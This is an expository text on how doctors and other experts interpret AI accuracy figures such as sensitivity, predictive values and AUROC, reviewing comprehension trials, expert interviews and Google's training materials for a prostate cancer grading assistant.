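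In a larger trial of several formats, reported in *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* (2015), Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues told 874 doctors about a patient with a 50 per cent chance of having an invented disease, "Green syndrome". She then tested positive on a blood test with 60 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, which raises the probability to 86 per cent. All the doctors saw a short text with the test's accuracy figures, and three of the four groups also saw a diagram. One group saw a nomogram, a set of scales on which the reader draws a straight line from the probability before the test to the probability after it. Another saw a graph with a curve for each test result, from which they could read the new probability. The third saw a tree that divided 1,000 similar patients by whether they had the disease, and then by test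 result.

| Format | Gave the correct probability | Would treat the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11.8% | 55.7% |
| Text and nomogram | 25.8% | 57.7% |
| Text and graph | 39.9% | 65.1% |
| Text and tree of counts | 35.3% | 64.3% |

Most participants in the tree group found the right number in the diagram, but many had trouble using it to calculate the probability. When asked how many patients with a positive result had the disease, 84 per cent correctly answered 300. Only 35 per cent gave the right probability, which required dividing 300 by the 350 patients who tested positive.

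A developer could spare clinicians this step by printing the predictive value for a clinic like theirs, but they may still misinterpret it. Ben-Shlomo and colleagues ended their study with a quiz that gave doctors the sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values of another test. Four of the five questions required the doctors only to pick out the right figure or subtract it from 100, yet on average they answered about two of the five correctly.

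### The area under the ROC curve

Papers on medical AI often report another figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). Many systems give each patient a score and flag those who score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises it in one number. The area is 1 for a perfect system and about 0.5 for one that guesses.

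The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.90 does not mean that the system is right 90 per cent of the time, or that 90 per cent of the patients it flags have the condition. A radiologist cannot work out either figure from the AUC alone, because both also depend on the threshold her hospital uses and on how common the condition is there.

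None of the 24 studies in the review by Whiting and colleagues tested whether clinicians understand the AUC. In one of those studies, fewer than 1 per cent of doctors said they knew and used ROC curves. *Knowledge and Awareness of Performance Metrics in Dental Image Analysis* (Ramani, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 dental clinicians and researchers on twelve multiple-choice questions about AI metrics. Participants answered 17.1 per cent of the questions fully correctly, or 25.9 per cent with credit for partly correct answers.

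Six of the questions described a task and asked which metric suited it. Each had five options, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Participants did best on the question about avoiding false positives in detecting tooth decay (37 per cent correct). They did worst on the question about predicting rare implant failures across different thresholds, where 17 per cent chose the expected answer, AUROC. That question may have been unfair, because the researchers' glossary describes a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, as particularly informative when the outcome is rare.

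Terminology caused some of the errors. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". When Ramani and colleagues asked which metrics show how well a system identifies positive cases, only 6 per cent of participants chose exactly the two correct answers, "sensitivity" and "recall". Another 48 per cent gave a partly correct answer, which the researchers attribute to people treating the two names as different measures. A dentist who understands sensitivity may therefore not recognise it when an AI product's documents call it "recall".

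The survey is a limited test of clinicians. Its participants were volunteers, recruited at first through an international network on AI in oral health, and 74 of the 100 worked mainly at academic institutions, so they may know more about AI than most dentists do. But choosing a metric for a research task is a researcher's job, and a dentist could fail at it and still understand a sensitivity figure in a product leaflet. Few studies test this more relevant skill. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 paper that proposes a framework for such skills, notes that research has mostly examined whether clinicians accept AI tools, and much less whether they can judge a model's performance.

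### "Likely", "common" and "rare"

Describing accuracy in words instead of figures also causes trouble, because people attach different numbers to the same word and often do not notice. For example, a developer might say that a system "usually" finds a collapsed lung or "rarely" raises a false alarm.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* how intelligence professionals understood the same phrase differently. In 1951 his office had warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that a senior official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

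Readers do not always interpret probability terms according to their official definitions. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent and "very unlikely" means one below 10 per cent. In 2009 Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people what probabilities they thought such terms conveyed in sentences from these reports. Their estimates were typically closer to 50 per cent than the definitions allow, even when they could look the definitions up. Interpretations also varied with people's views on climate change.

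On drug leaflets in the European Union, a "common" side effect is officially one that affects between 1 and 10 per cent of users. In 2004 Knapp, Raynor and Berry asked patients taking statins how likely they were to become constipated. Those who read that constipation was "common" put the chance at 34 per cent on average, while those who read that it affected 2.5 per cent of users put it at about 8 per cent. A 2013 survey by Ziegler and colleagues found that professionals make similar errors. German doctors, pharmacists and lawyers tended to give words such as "common" much higher percentages than the official ranges.

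Readers come closer to the intended meaning of a probability word when the sentence also gives its number range. Budescu and colleagues found this with climate statements, and in 2014 they reported the same result from samples in 24 countries. In 2019 Wintle and colleagues tested 924 people online on the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. When the range stood in brackets after the word, 66 per cent of interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 32 per cent when participants saw no range. The ranges made little difference when they were behind a link or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer.

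These experiments deal with the chance of an event, and none used a description of an AI system. But readers can also differ in how they interpret a phrase such as "misses many collapsed lungs in patients lying down". One radiologist may take "many" to mean one in ten and another four in ten, so they could reach opposite conclusions about whether to check the films. "Misses many (about 35 in 100)" would leave less room for interpretation.

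Words can also describe how informative a test is. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which for a positive result is how many times more likely that result is in a person with the condition than in a person without it. Only 17 per cent of the health professionals in one study could define the term. Researchers have tried replacing the number with a plain explanation or with labels from "quite useless" to "very strong". In some of the studies that Whiting and colleagues collected, doctors estimated the probability of disease better with such wording than with sensitivity and specificity, and in others they did no better or worse.

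Readers who put figures into their own words may lose important qualifications. Zhelev, Garside and Hyde (2013), in *A qualitative study into the difficulties experienced by healthcare decision makers*, asked people to read reviews of medical test accuracy and report the main points as if to a policy committee. Clinicians with little knowledge of research methods tended to ignore the caveats and turn the results into simpler statements with clear implications for practice. Some mixed in their own preconceptions and reached conclusions that the review did not support. Those with the least background relied almost entirely on the reviewers' written conclusions, so the wording of a descriptive summary is especially important for them.

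### From understanding to decisions

Doctors who understand a figure better may also decide differently. In the trial by Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, about 65 per cent of those who saw the graph said they would treat the patient, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw only text. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each doctor's probability estimate, which suggests that the graph changed decisions by changing the estimates. The tree of counts had a similar but less certain effect on decisions. The researchers had not defined a correct decision, so the trial does not show that the additional treatment was a good idea.

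An earlier experiment, which Ben-Shlomo and colleagues summarise, found no such effect. Doctors had to decide how to manage a five-month-old girl who might have whooping cough. Giving them a test's sensitivity and specificity, with or without definitions, did not change what they said they would do. Many doctors may not use these figures. In one study reviewed by Whiting and colleagues, 82 per cent of doctors said they used sensitivity and specificity, but only 58 per cent used them when interpreting results.

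These tests measure only part of what relying on an AI system appropriately requires. Participants estimated a probability from a test result without having examined the patient or formed a view that the result might contradict, and they did not see a series of cases in which the test was sometimes wrong. A radiologist may know that 32 per cent of a system's flags are correct and still dismiss a flag that contradicts her own reading, or accept one on a blurred film even though the system is usually wrong on such films.

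## Interviews with experts about what they want to know

Interviewers can ask professionals what they want to know about an AI system and in what form, whereas comprehension tests measure how well professionals understand figures that a researcher has chosen. Some experts ask for sensitivity and specificity, while others find such figures hard to act on and would rather know where the system goes wrong.

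### What pathologists asked about an AI assistant

For *Hello AI*, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after they saw an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know far more than the reasons behind each prediction. Before using the system, they wanted to know what it was like in general, much as they would with a colleague who gives second opinions. A pathologist learns such a colleague's standards and whether they match her own way of diagnosing, and she takes this into account when she reads the colleague's opinion.

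Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, later sorted the requests into four kinds when they built training materials for a prostate cancer assistant. The first was about capabilities and limitations. Pathologists wanted to know how well the assistant performs overall and how it copes with slides that people find difficult, such as those with crushed tissue. They also needed warning of errors that no human would make. For example, an image model may label one half of a gland cancerous and the other half healthy. A pathologist who sees such an error without warning may doubt everything else the assistant produces, even if it is reliable on most slides.

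They also asked about functionality, meaning what information the assistant uses, such as the patient's history. The answer affects how much weight a user should give to her own knowledge. Health Education England, which oversaw training for England's National Health Service (NHS), gives a similar example in its research on clinicians' confidence in AI. A family doctor uses AI to assess a skin lesion on a patient with strong risk factors for skin cancer, and the AI's answer is "benign". She may reassure the patient if she knows that the AI has taken the risk factors into account, but otherwise she may ignore the answer and refer the patient to a specialist.

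An AI's "medical point of view", as Cai and colleagues call it, covers who supplied the answers it learned from and whether it tends to grade cancers too severely or too leniently. Nobody can look up a tumour's true grade, because a grade is a pathologist's judgement. An accuracy of 90 per cent therefore means 90 per cent agreement with particular pathologists. A hospital whose own pathologists grade more severely than they do would probably disagree with the AI more often.

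Finally, the experts asked for the assistant's design objective. Developers may build an assistant to work alone or with a person, to favour sensitivity or specificity, or to make up for mistakes that pathologists often make. Other things being equal, a flag is weaker evidence of cancer if the developers tuned the system to miss as few cancers as possible than if they tuned it to avoid false alarms.

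The pathologists asked about the AI's overall performance, but Cai and colleagues found that common metrics such as precision and recall (positive predictive value and sensitivity) were not enough. Users did not know how to use these metrics to plan when to rely on the AI, partly because they did not know their own accuracy on each type of case and so could not tell where the AI was more accurate than they were.

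Accuracy figures also do not distinguish between grading a cancer too severely and grading it too leniently. These errors can have quite different consequences for the patient, and pathologists were often concerned about which one they risked.

The pathologists also wanted figures that started from their own first impression of a slide, whereas accuracy metrics usually start from the reference answer. A pathologist who thinks a cancer belongs in grade group 2 wants to know how likely it is that she is over-grading a less severe group 1 cancer, and how likely the AI is to make the same mistake. Like a positive predictive value, this figure starts from something the user can see. To calculate it, a developer needs pathologists' readings as well as the AI's.

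### Doctors who ask for sensitivity and specificity

Some primary care doctors in Singapore did ask for the standard figures. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic that had begun to sort chest X-rays with an AI system, Lunit INSIGHT CXR. When the AI found an X-ray normal, the doctor could act on the result straight away, and a radiologist reported on the X-ray by the following day. X-rays the AI flagged as abnormal went to a radiologist the same day.

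One doctor said she would trust the AI only if it met the same standards as any other medical investigation. She wanted to know "what's the sensitivity, what's the specificity, what's the gold standard we are comparing against?" The gold standard, or reference standard, is the method that determines which answers count as right, so her last question resembles the pathologists' question about who supplied the answers.

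Another doctor remembered from a briefing that the AI's sensitivity was "quite high", which reassured her that a film was "most likely to be normal when it's reported normal". The negative predictive value measures how often that is true, and it depends on specificity and prevalence as well as sensitivity. In an earlier validation, the AI had a sensitivity of 93.2 per cent, a specificity of 71.7 per cent and a negative predictive value of 91.3 per cent. These figures support her conclusion, although about nine in every 100 films that the AI reported normal were abnormal.

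The three figures are consistent only if about half of the films in the validation were abnormal, and that proportion may have been different among the clinic's patients. Over ten weeks in 2025, the AI flagged 410 of 587 films (70 per cent). If its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the validation, about 64 per cent of the films were abnormal, as were about 14 per cent of those it cleared. But Kuang and colleagues note that many chest X-rays in primary care show nothing clinically important. The AI may have raised more false alarms than the validation suggested, or flagged abnormalities that did not matter. A doctor who knew only the AI's sensitivity would not have expected either.

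The clinic had lowered the system's threshold so that it would miss fewer abnormal films, and doctors noticed more false alarms as a result. One said that the system tended to "overcall certain things", so he preferred to wait for the radiologist's report when it flagged a film. Doctors also said that the AI could not compare a film with the patient's earlier ones, so it would flag a patch of pneumonia even if the patch was shrinking. One doctor did not know what to decide when the AI highlighted many areas at once. New users could have received all of this in advance as behaviour descriptions.

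Doctors' experience with an AI is not always a reliable guide. Their confidence in the AI grew when its output matched the radiologist's report or their own reading. The radiologist's report is a reasonable check, but a match with the doctor's own reading is weaker evidence because the doctor and the AI may have missed the same thing.

Some doctors wanted to know what the AI was for before they asked about its accuracy, and one wanted the institution to explain this. These doctors were used to waiting about an hour and a half for a radiologist's report and saw no reason to change. Doctors who worried that an urgent X-ray might go unread for hours were more willing to try the AI. It also seemed more valuable to doctors who were confident in reading X-rays themselves, perhaps because they were more willing to act before the radiologist's report arrived.

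According to Health Education England, specialists may judge an AI by its effect on treatment or on patients' outcomes rather than by its numerical accuracy. Neither a sensitivity figure nor a list of weaknesses would provide evidence of those effects.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz et al., 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta, most of them in intensive care or emergency medicine. Forty-five agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, but only 27 agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Forty-three would trust an AI's recommendations for a stable patient, compared with 25 for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

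The survey was about AI recommendations in general, so it cannot show whether this drop in trust was well calibrated. AI systems may be less accurate with critically ill patients. Or the clinicians may have expected the same accuracy but wanted more certainty before risking a mistake with someone so ill. In that case, their answers reflected how willing they were to rely on an AI rather than how much they trusted it.

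Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them pairs of mock alerts that encouraged doctors to change the type of fluid they had ordered for an infected patient. Seven of the 11 preferred a recommendation linked to evidence. This is weak evidence that clinicians prefer such links, since 11 coin tosses would give at least seven heads about 27 per cent of the time. The alerts in each pair also differed in several ways.

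### Child welfare workers and weather forecasters

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses administrative records about the family to give screeners a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home if the county investigates. The county's Department of Human Services wants the tool to help screeners overlook fewer children at risk, avoid intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Screeners always have discretion over how to use the score.

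Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied the screeners through contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it. They found that the screeners' reliance on the score depended partly on organisational pressures and incentives, on what screeners knew about a family that the model did not capture, and on how they thought the tool's abilities compared with their own. Screeners were also aware that the score did not always predict what they were trying to decide.

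GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of a companion study, illustrates this last point with a worker's objection that someone's time in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". An old prison sentence might still help predict whether the authorities will remove a child, so the score could be accurate even if the objection is fair. An accuracy statistic for predicting removal would not answer the objection, because the worker was concerned with the present situation. The pathologists' question about the design objective applies here too, because users need to know what a system predicts before they can interpret its accuracy.

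Workers' beliefs about a score's limits may be wrong. In the companion study, their decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations, whether or not they intended this, but that does not show that they overruled the score in the right cases.

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service (NWS). They asked how the forecasters decide which "guidance" (model output) to use when preparing a forecast, and how attributes such as the AI technique and its training affect whether they find new guidance trustworthy. Earlier research, mostly on other users, had pointed to training, interactivity and performance as factors in trust.

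Forecasters soon find out whether a forecast was right, while a call screener who decides against an investigation may never find out whether the child was safe. Meteorologists routinely compare forecasts with the actual weather, a practice they call verification, and they can look back at how a model handled a particular storm. They can therefore learn how accurate a model is for different kinds of weather.

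### Whether the experts want different things

The pathologists, the Singapore doctors and the call screeners had some of the same concerns, although they expressed them differently.

| Concern | Pathologists | Chest X-ray doctors | Call screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system's answers are measured against | Who supplied the grades | The gold standard | Whether the score predicts what they are deciding |
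| What the system leaves out | Possibly the patient's history | Earlier X-rays and the clinical context | Facts about the family that the model does not capture |
| How the system compares with the user | Accuracy of both on each type of case | Whether its output matches their own reading | The tool's abilities relative to their own |

Sensitivity and specificity also partly answer the pathologists' question about which way the AI errs. The main difference is that some experts wanted standard figures, while others needed help turning them into a plan.

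Experts may need different information for different decisions. Those deciding whether to adopt a tool need evidence that it has passed a fair test, which sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard can provide, while those deciding about a patient need to know how the tool performs with similar patients. The Singapore doctor who asked about the gold standard was explaining what she would need to trust the AI at all. Her colleagues' remarks about overcalling and earlier X-rays were about how to interpret particular results. The pathologists wanted descriptions before using the assistant, but mainly so that they could plan for particular kinds of slide.

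The difference may also come from the task. The Singapore system sorts films into normal and abnormal, so one sensitivity and one specificity describe its errors fairly well. Prostate cancer has several grades, and those two figures cannot show which ones an AI confuses. The Singapore doctors could also wait for a radiologist, so they had less need to work out for themselves when the AI was wrong. None of the research teams set out to compare the two forms of information for each decision, so the interviews do not rule out either explanation.

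Health Education England's interviewees also disagreed about whether an AI should give a probability or a plain answer for a single patient. Some always valued more context, while others preferred one clear recommendation and wanted the AI to offer no opinion when it was too uncertain. Clinicians may especially want a clear recommendation when they are short of time or near the limits of their expertise. This is worrying because interviewees also warned that junior clinicians may accept an AI's advice uncritically when they have little experience of a condition.

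An AI system can give some warnings itself, when they are relevant. Health Education England describes a system that looks for lung tumours and receives an X-ray of a patient who has had part of a lung removed, when its training data included no such X-rays. If the developers have built in outlier detection, the system detects that the image is unusual and warns the doctor that its answer is less reliable than normal. The doctor would then not have to remember this limitation from her own training.

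Health Education England's interviewees, like the pathologists in *Hello AI*, compared AI with a colleague. They suggested treating its output like a report from an outside specialist who has only some of the relevant information. Colleagues do not always explain themselves fully either. One of the 25 pathologists interviewed for *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* remarked that experienced pathologists can recognise a picture at a glance, whereas a junior describes each layer and cell type in turn. Doctors presumably accept such quick judgements because they know the colleague's record and habits, and they could learn the same things about an AI.

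### What experts' requests can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to find questions developers have not thought of. A developer with an excellent accuracy figure might never guess that pathologists worry about over-grading, or that call screeners doubt whether the score predicts the right thing. Interviews also show which terms users already know. A Singapore doctor who speaks of "overcalling" would probably understand a warning that used the word.

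Interviews are less useful for finding out what experts have not thought of. Health Education England's interviewees said that most healthcare workers do not know enough to ask meaningful questions about AI models. The doctor who took comfort from a high sensitivity, for example, was relying on the wrong figure. Users may therefore need information that none of them asks for.

Experts may also ask for information that does not help them. Health Education England's interviewees wanted AI systems to explain their predictions, but its report warns that current explanations can mislead users about individual cases. In one example, a system that detects collapsed lungs highlights the same regions of the X-ray for most patients, whether or not they have a collapsed lung and wherever the collapse is. A radiologist might find the highlighting reassuring, but it would not help her judge whether the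 prediction was right.

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study with 20 user interface designers. That study described in detail what users want to know about AI, but gave no evidence that the explanations it recommended would answer their questions. To find that out, researchers have to give people the information and measure what they do with it. The survey answers in Atlanta have the same weakness, because an increase in trust is not always an improvement.

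The choice of interviewers and interviewees can also affect the answers. One of the Singapore researchers oversaw the AI programme and sat in on two sessions, then stopped attending so that doctors would feel free to criticise it. The team interviewed only doctors who had used the system at least once, so the interviews left out anyone who had refused to use it. Several of the Atlanta researchers were involved in the clinical trial that the mock alerts came from, and they acknowledge that this may have biased them in favour of such systems.

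Even a useful request may be impossible to meet. Jin and colleagues mention a clinical decision support project in which designers followed only the users' requirements and arrived at a technically unachievable solution. Requests for performance information may be achievable but require extra labelling. Before developers can tell pathologists how well an AI handles crushed tissue, someone has to go through the test slides and mark those with crushed tissue.

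## Training pathologists to use a prostate cancer grading assistant

A team at Google had to do this kind of extra labelling when it prepared pathologists to use an AI assistant that grades prostate biopsies. Cai and colleagues describe how the team first tried standard metrics, found that pathologists could not use them, and gradually turned them into descriptions and brief usage advice.

### Prostate cancer grades

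A prostate biopsy is a small tissue sample taken with a needle. The pathologist looks for cancer and assigns each cancerous region a Gleason pattern from 3 to 5, in order of increasing severity. The mix of patterns determines the grade group, from 1 (the mildest) to 5. Cancer that is all pattern 3 is grade group 1, also written "3+3". Cancer that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 is grade group 2, or "3+4".

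Many men in grade group 1 have active surveillance, which means regular check-ups instead of treatment. A higher grade may lead to radiation or an operation to remove the prostate, both of which can have painful side effects. Over-grading can therefore lead to an unnecessary operation, and under-grading can delay needed treatment.

According to Google's *Using AI to identify the aggressiveness of prostate cancer* (2020), pathologists disagree about a tumour's grade up to 50 per cent of the time. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* notes that pathologists must estimate complex patterns by eye and that experts have revised the grading rules several times. In a test on 498 tumour samples, Google's AI graded 72 per cent correctly, while 19 general pathologists averaged 58 per cent. A grade counted as correct if it matched the one chosen by prostate cancer specialists,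 who also sometimes disagreed with one another.

### Why precision and recall did not give pathologists a plan

Pathologists could not act on the AI's precision and recall partly because they did not know their own accuracy. Google's engineers measured the accuracy of both the pathologists and the AI for each grade, but Cai and colleagues found that this comparison was still not enough for pathologists to work out when to rely on the AI.

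An example shows what was still missing. Suppose specialists have put 100 biopsies in grade group 1 and 100 in grade group 2. A pathologist grades 70 of the group 1 biopsies and 90 of the group 2 biopsies correctly, so she tends to over-grade. The AI grades 90 in each group correctly, and its errors are independent of hers.

| Pathologist's first impression | AI's answer | Biopsies | Truly group 1 | Truly group 2 |
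|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 64 | 63 | 1 |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 84 | 3 | 81 |

The AI's precision and recall are both 90 per cent for each group, but the pathologist needs to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with her. When she leans towards group 2 and the AI assigns group 1, the AI is right on 27 of 36 biopsies (75 per cent), compared with only 9 of 16 (56 per cent) when she leans towards group 1 and the AI assigns group 2.

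On her own, she would grade 160 biopsies correctly. If she always followed the AI, she would get 180 right. If she switched to group 1 whenever the AI suggested it, and otherwise kept to her first impression, she would get 178 right. This rule gives her nearly all the benefit of following the AI, but she would need a table like this one to find it. A real team would have to count the four combinations on slides that both pathologists and the AI had graded, because their errors may well overlap.

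### From the comparison to usage advice

The Google engineers had originally compared the AI with unassisted general pathologists to find out how good the AI was. They found that it was substantially better at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. This identified a type of case on which the AI could help, but not which mistake it would help pathologists avoid.

The team therefore looked at the direction of the errors and at the questions pathologists asked about their own first impressions. It concluded that an important benefit of the AI was keeping pathologists from over-grading group 1 cancers as group 2. It advised pathologists who are unsure between the two groups to "carefully consider the AI's suggestion" when the AI assigns group 1, to avoid over-grading.

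A pathologist can tell whether this advice applies before she knows the true grade, because it depends only on her doubt and the AI's answer. The advice also includes a reason, so a pathologist who knows that she rarely over-grades can give it less weight. However, it includes no accuracy figure, so she does not learn whether the AI is right in 60 or 90 per cent of such cases. In the hypothetical example, she would be wrong to switch in a quarter of them. The advice also does not cover the opposite disagreement, in which she leans towards group 1 and the AI assigns group 2.

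That disagreement may matter more with a different AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Active Surveillance and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of men on active surveillance whom pathologists had placed in grade group 1. The AI sometimes gave the initial biopsy a higher grade. *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that an algorithm called AIRAProstate upgraded the cancers of some surveillance patients. Of the 29 who then had surgery, 28 had pattern 4 or worse in the removed tissue.

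This does not prove that the algorithm read all 28 biopsies correctly, since the needle may have missed the worst part of a tumour. Still, a pathologist who had learned from Google's advice to worry mainly about over-grading might dismiss such an upgrade too quickly. Developers need to work out the advice again for each AI, and probably for each group of users.

### The work behind the descriptions

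Pathologists find it hard to grade tissue that has a cribriform pattern, in which cancerous glands look like a sieve, or artefacts, which are changes caused by taking or preparing the sample. At first, the Google team could not tell them how the AI performed on tissue with either feature, because its experts had labelled slides with the Gleason grades needed to train the AI but had not recorded which slides showed these features.

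Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so the team did not immediately pay for more of it just to improve the training materials. It paid for more later, when the AI's performance had stopped improving much and engineers thought that studying its errors might help. The new labels covered artefacts and different forms of the most severe pattern, among other things. They helped improve the AI and allowed the team to calculate its performance on each type of tissue. A developer already satisfied with its AI has less reason to pay for such labels.

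Labels do not help much if a type of tissue is rare in the test set. A type found in one biopsy in 20 would appear in only 12 of 240. If the AI graded nine of those 12 correctly, its true accuracy on such tissue could plausibly be from about 43 to 95 per cent, so a developer could not responsibly say whether the AI graded it well or badly.

The team also wanted to warn pathologists about errors that no human would make. The engineers who had built different parts of the AI each knew of some, but nobody had kept a list, so the team collected their anecdotes and looked for a way to explain them. It told pathologists that the AI learns to associate visual patterns with diseases and has no explicit training in biology, and it gave one or two examples of the errors that result. Because the team had only anecdotes, it could prepare pathologists for strange results but could not say how often to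 expect them.

Cai and colleagues also wrote a list of questions to help other teams describe their AI systems. When they tried it out, an engineer answered the question about the system's inputs with "images and metadata", which was accurate but did not help a doctor decide what to do. The researchers changed the question to "What inputs does it not take in that a doctor would normally consider?" The engineer then explained that the system had not been trained on how a disease progresses over time, so a doctor would know to consider progression herself.

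Some of the pathologists' comments led the team to change the AI itself. Pathologists worried much more about missed tumours than false alarms, because they could check a false alarm but might never look again at an area the AI had passed over. The team adjusted the AI to miss less tumour and collected more training examples of tissue that pathologists found tricky, such as artefacts and pre-cancerous growths. After changes like these, a developer has to measure performance again, or the descriptions of the AI may no longer be true.

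Much of this was extra work because the team began it after building part of the AI. Cai and colleagues recommend starting earlier. Developers can study pathologists' weaknesses before they have a working AI, and they can reuse general explanations of how image models learn. They can describe where a particular AI fails only after they have built it.

### The trial with 20 pathologists

The team put its materials into presentation slides, which pathologists read before a trial of the assistant. Besides the advice and the warnings, the slides explained how to use the software, what data the AI had learned from, and who had labelled it. They also compared the AI's strengths and weaknesses with those of general pathologists. Participants reviewed biopsies over eight weeks and received a short summary of the materials each week.

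*Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 20 general pathologists graded biopsies from 240 patients twice, once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers randomly assigned the pathologists to two groups, which used the AI in opposite orders and switched between working with and without it after every ten cases. A grade counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of specialists in urological pathology.

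| Biopsies | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Improvement (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.7% | 75.3% | 5.6 points (3.2 to 7.9) |
| Grade group 1 | 72.3% | 78.5% | 6.2 points (2.7 to 9.8) |

Pathologists also worked faster, felt more confident and agreed with one another more often when they used the AI. Each of them graded the same biopsies with and without it, so neither easier cases nor better pathologists can explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the assistant helped people who had received the training, but not that the training itself helped, because everyone received it.

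The participants thought it had. Seventeen completed a survey afterwards, and many named the advice about grade groups 1 and 2 as the most valuable part of the materials. One remembered "to really pay attention when the Assistant called 3+3" while they were considering 3+4. Others had become more aware of their tendency to over-grade. A few said the warnings had made the AI's odd mistakes less surprising.

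Many also thought it important that the developers had tested the AI against specialists' grades. One participant might have ignored the AI in favour of a first impression if they had not known how its agreement with specialists compared with that of general pathologists. This is information about overall accuracy, so the survey does not show that such information was useless to pathologists. It seems to have helped them decide whether to take the AI seriously, while the advice helped them with particular biopsies.

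These comments are limited evidence. Four of the five researchers who wrote the case study had also worked on the trial, and participants may have been polite about the team's materials. Some participants said they would have trusted the AI less without the training, but this does not show that the training improved their calibration.

### Whether remembering the advice improved accuracy

In the survey, nine of the 17 pathologists mentioned the advice and eight did not. Cai and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two groups.

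| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the advice (9) | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
| Did not recall it (8) | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant with the AI (p = 0.003), but was small without it and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.48). The result without AI makes it less likely that those who recalled the advice were simply better pathologists, and suggests that they made better use of the AI, possibly because of the advice.

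However, the pathologists who remembered the advice were not assigned to do so. They may have been more interested in the assistant, read all the materials more carefully and looked at its predictions for longer. Those differences could have improved their results with the AI, but not without it, even if the advice had no effect. The causation may also be reversed, because pathologists who often changed a grade after the AI predicted group 1 had more reason to remember a sentence about doing so.

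"Recalled" is also a rough measure, because the survey asked what participants had found memorable and did not test their memory of the advice. A pathologist who used the advice but wrote about the specialists' grades would count as not having recalled it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this comparison after the trial and that it cannot establish causation. They could also have divided the pathologists in other ways, such as by whether they mentioned the warnings.

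A further problem is that a significant difference with the AI and a non-significant one without it do not show that the groups' gains differed. The gains were 7 and 3 points, and Cai and colleagues report no test of the four-point gap. Their published t values imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for the comparison with AI and 2.7 points for the one without. If the two comparisons were independent, the standard error of the gap would be:

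√(1.6² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.1 points

The gap would then be about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two. This estimate is rough because the published averages are rounded and because the same pathologists worked in both conditions, which probably makes the true standard error smaller. The gap may be real, but 17 people are too few to be confident of it.

It would be more informative to look only at biopsies where the advice applied. If it worked, pathologists who recalled it should have done better mainly when they hesitated between grade groups 1 and 2 and the AI assigned group 1. Cai and colleagues report only overall accuracy for pathologists who did and didn't recall the advice. In the trial as a whole, the AI improved accuracy by 6.2 points on grade group 1 biopsies, hardly more than the 5.6 points for all biopsies. These estimates show no sign of an extra benefit where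 the advice should have helped most, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

The advice may also have improved pathologists' work without the AI. They read the materials before the trial began, so those who learned that they tended to over-grade could correct for it on every biopsy. One participant learned "that I should try not to overdiagnose 3+4", which pathologists can do without the AI. Comparing the two conditions would not reveal any such benefit, because accuracy would rise in both.

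Other assistants have improved grading without Google's advice. *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020) tested one with 14 readers and 160 biopsies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) studied AI assistance in British hospitals. Such studies can help a hospital decide whether to buy an assistant, but they do not show what to tell the pathologists who will use it.

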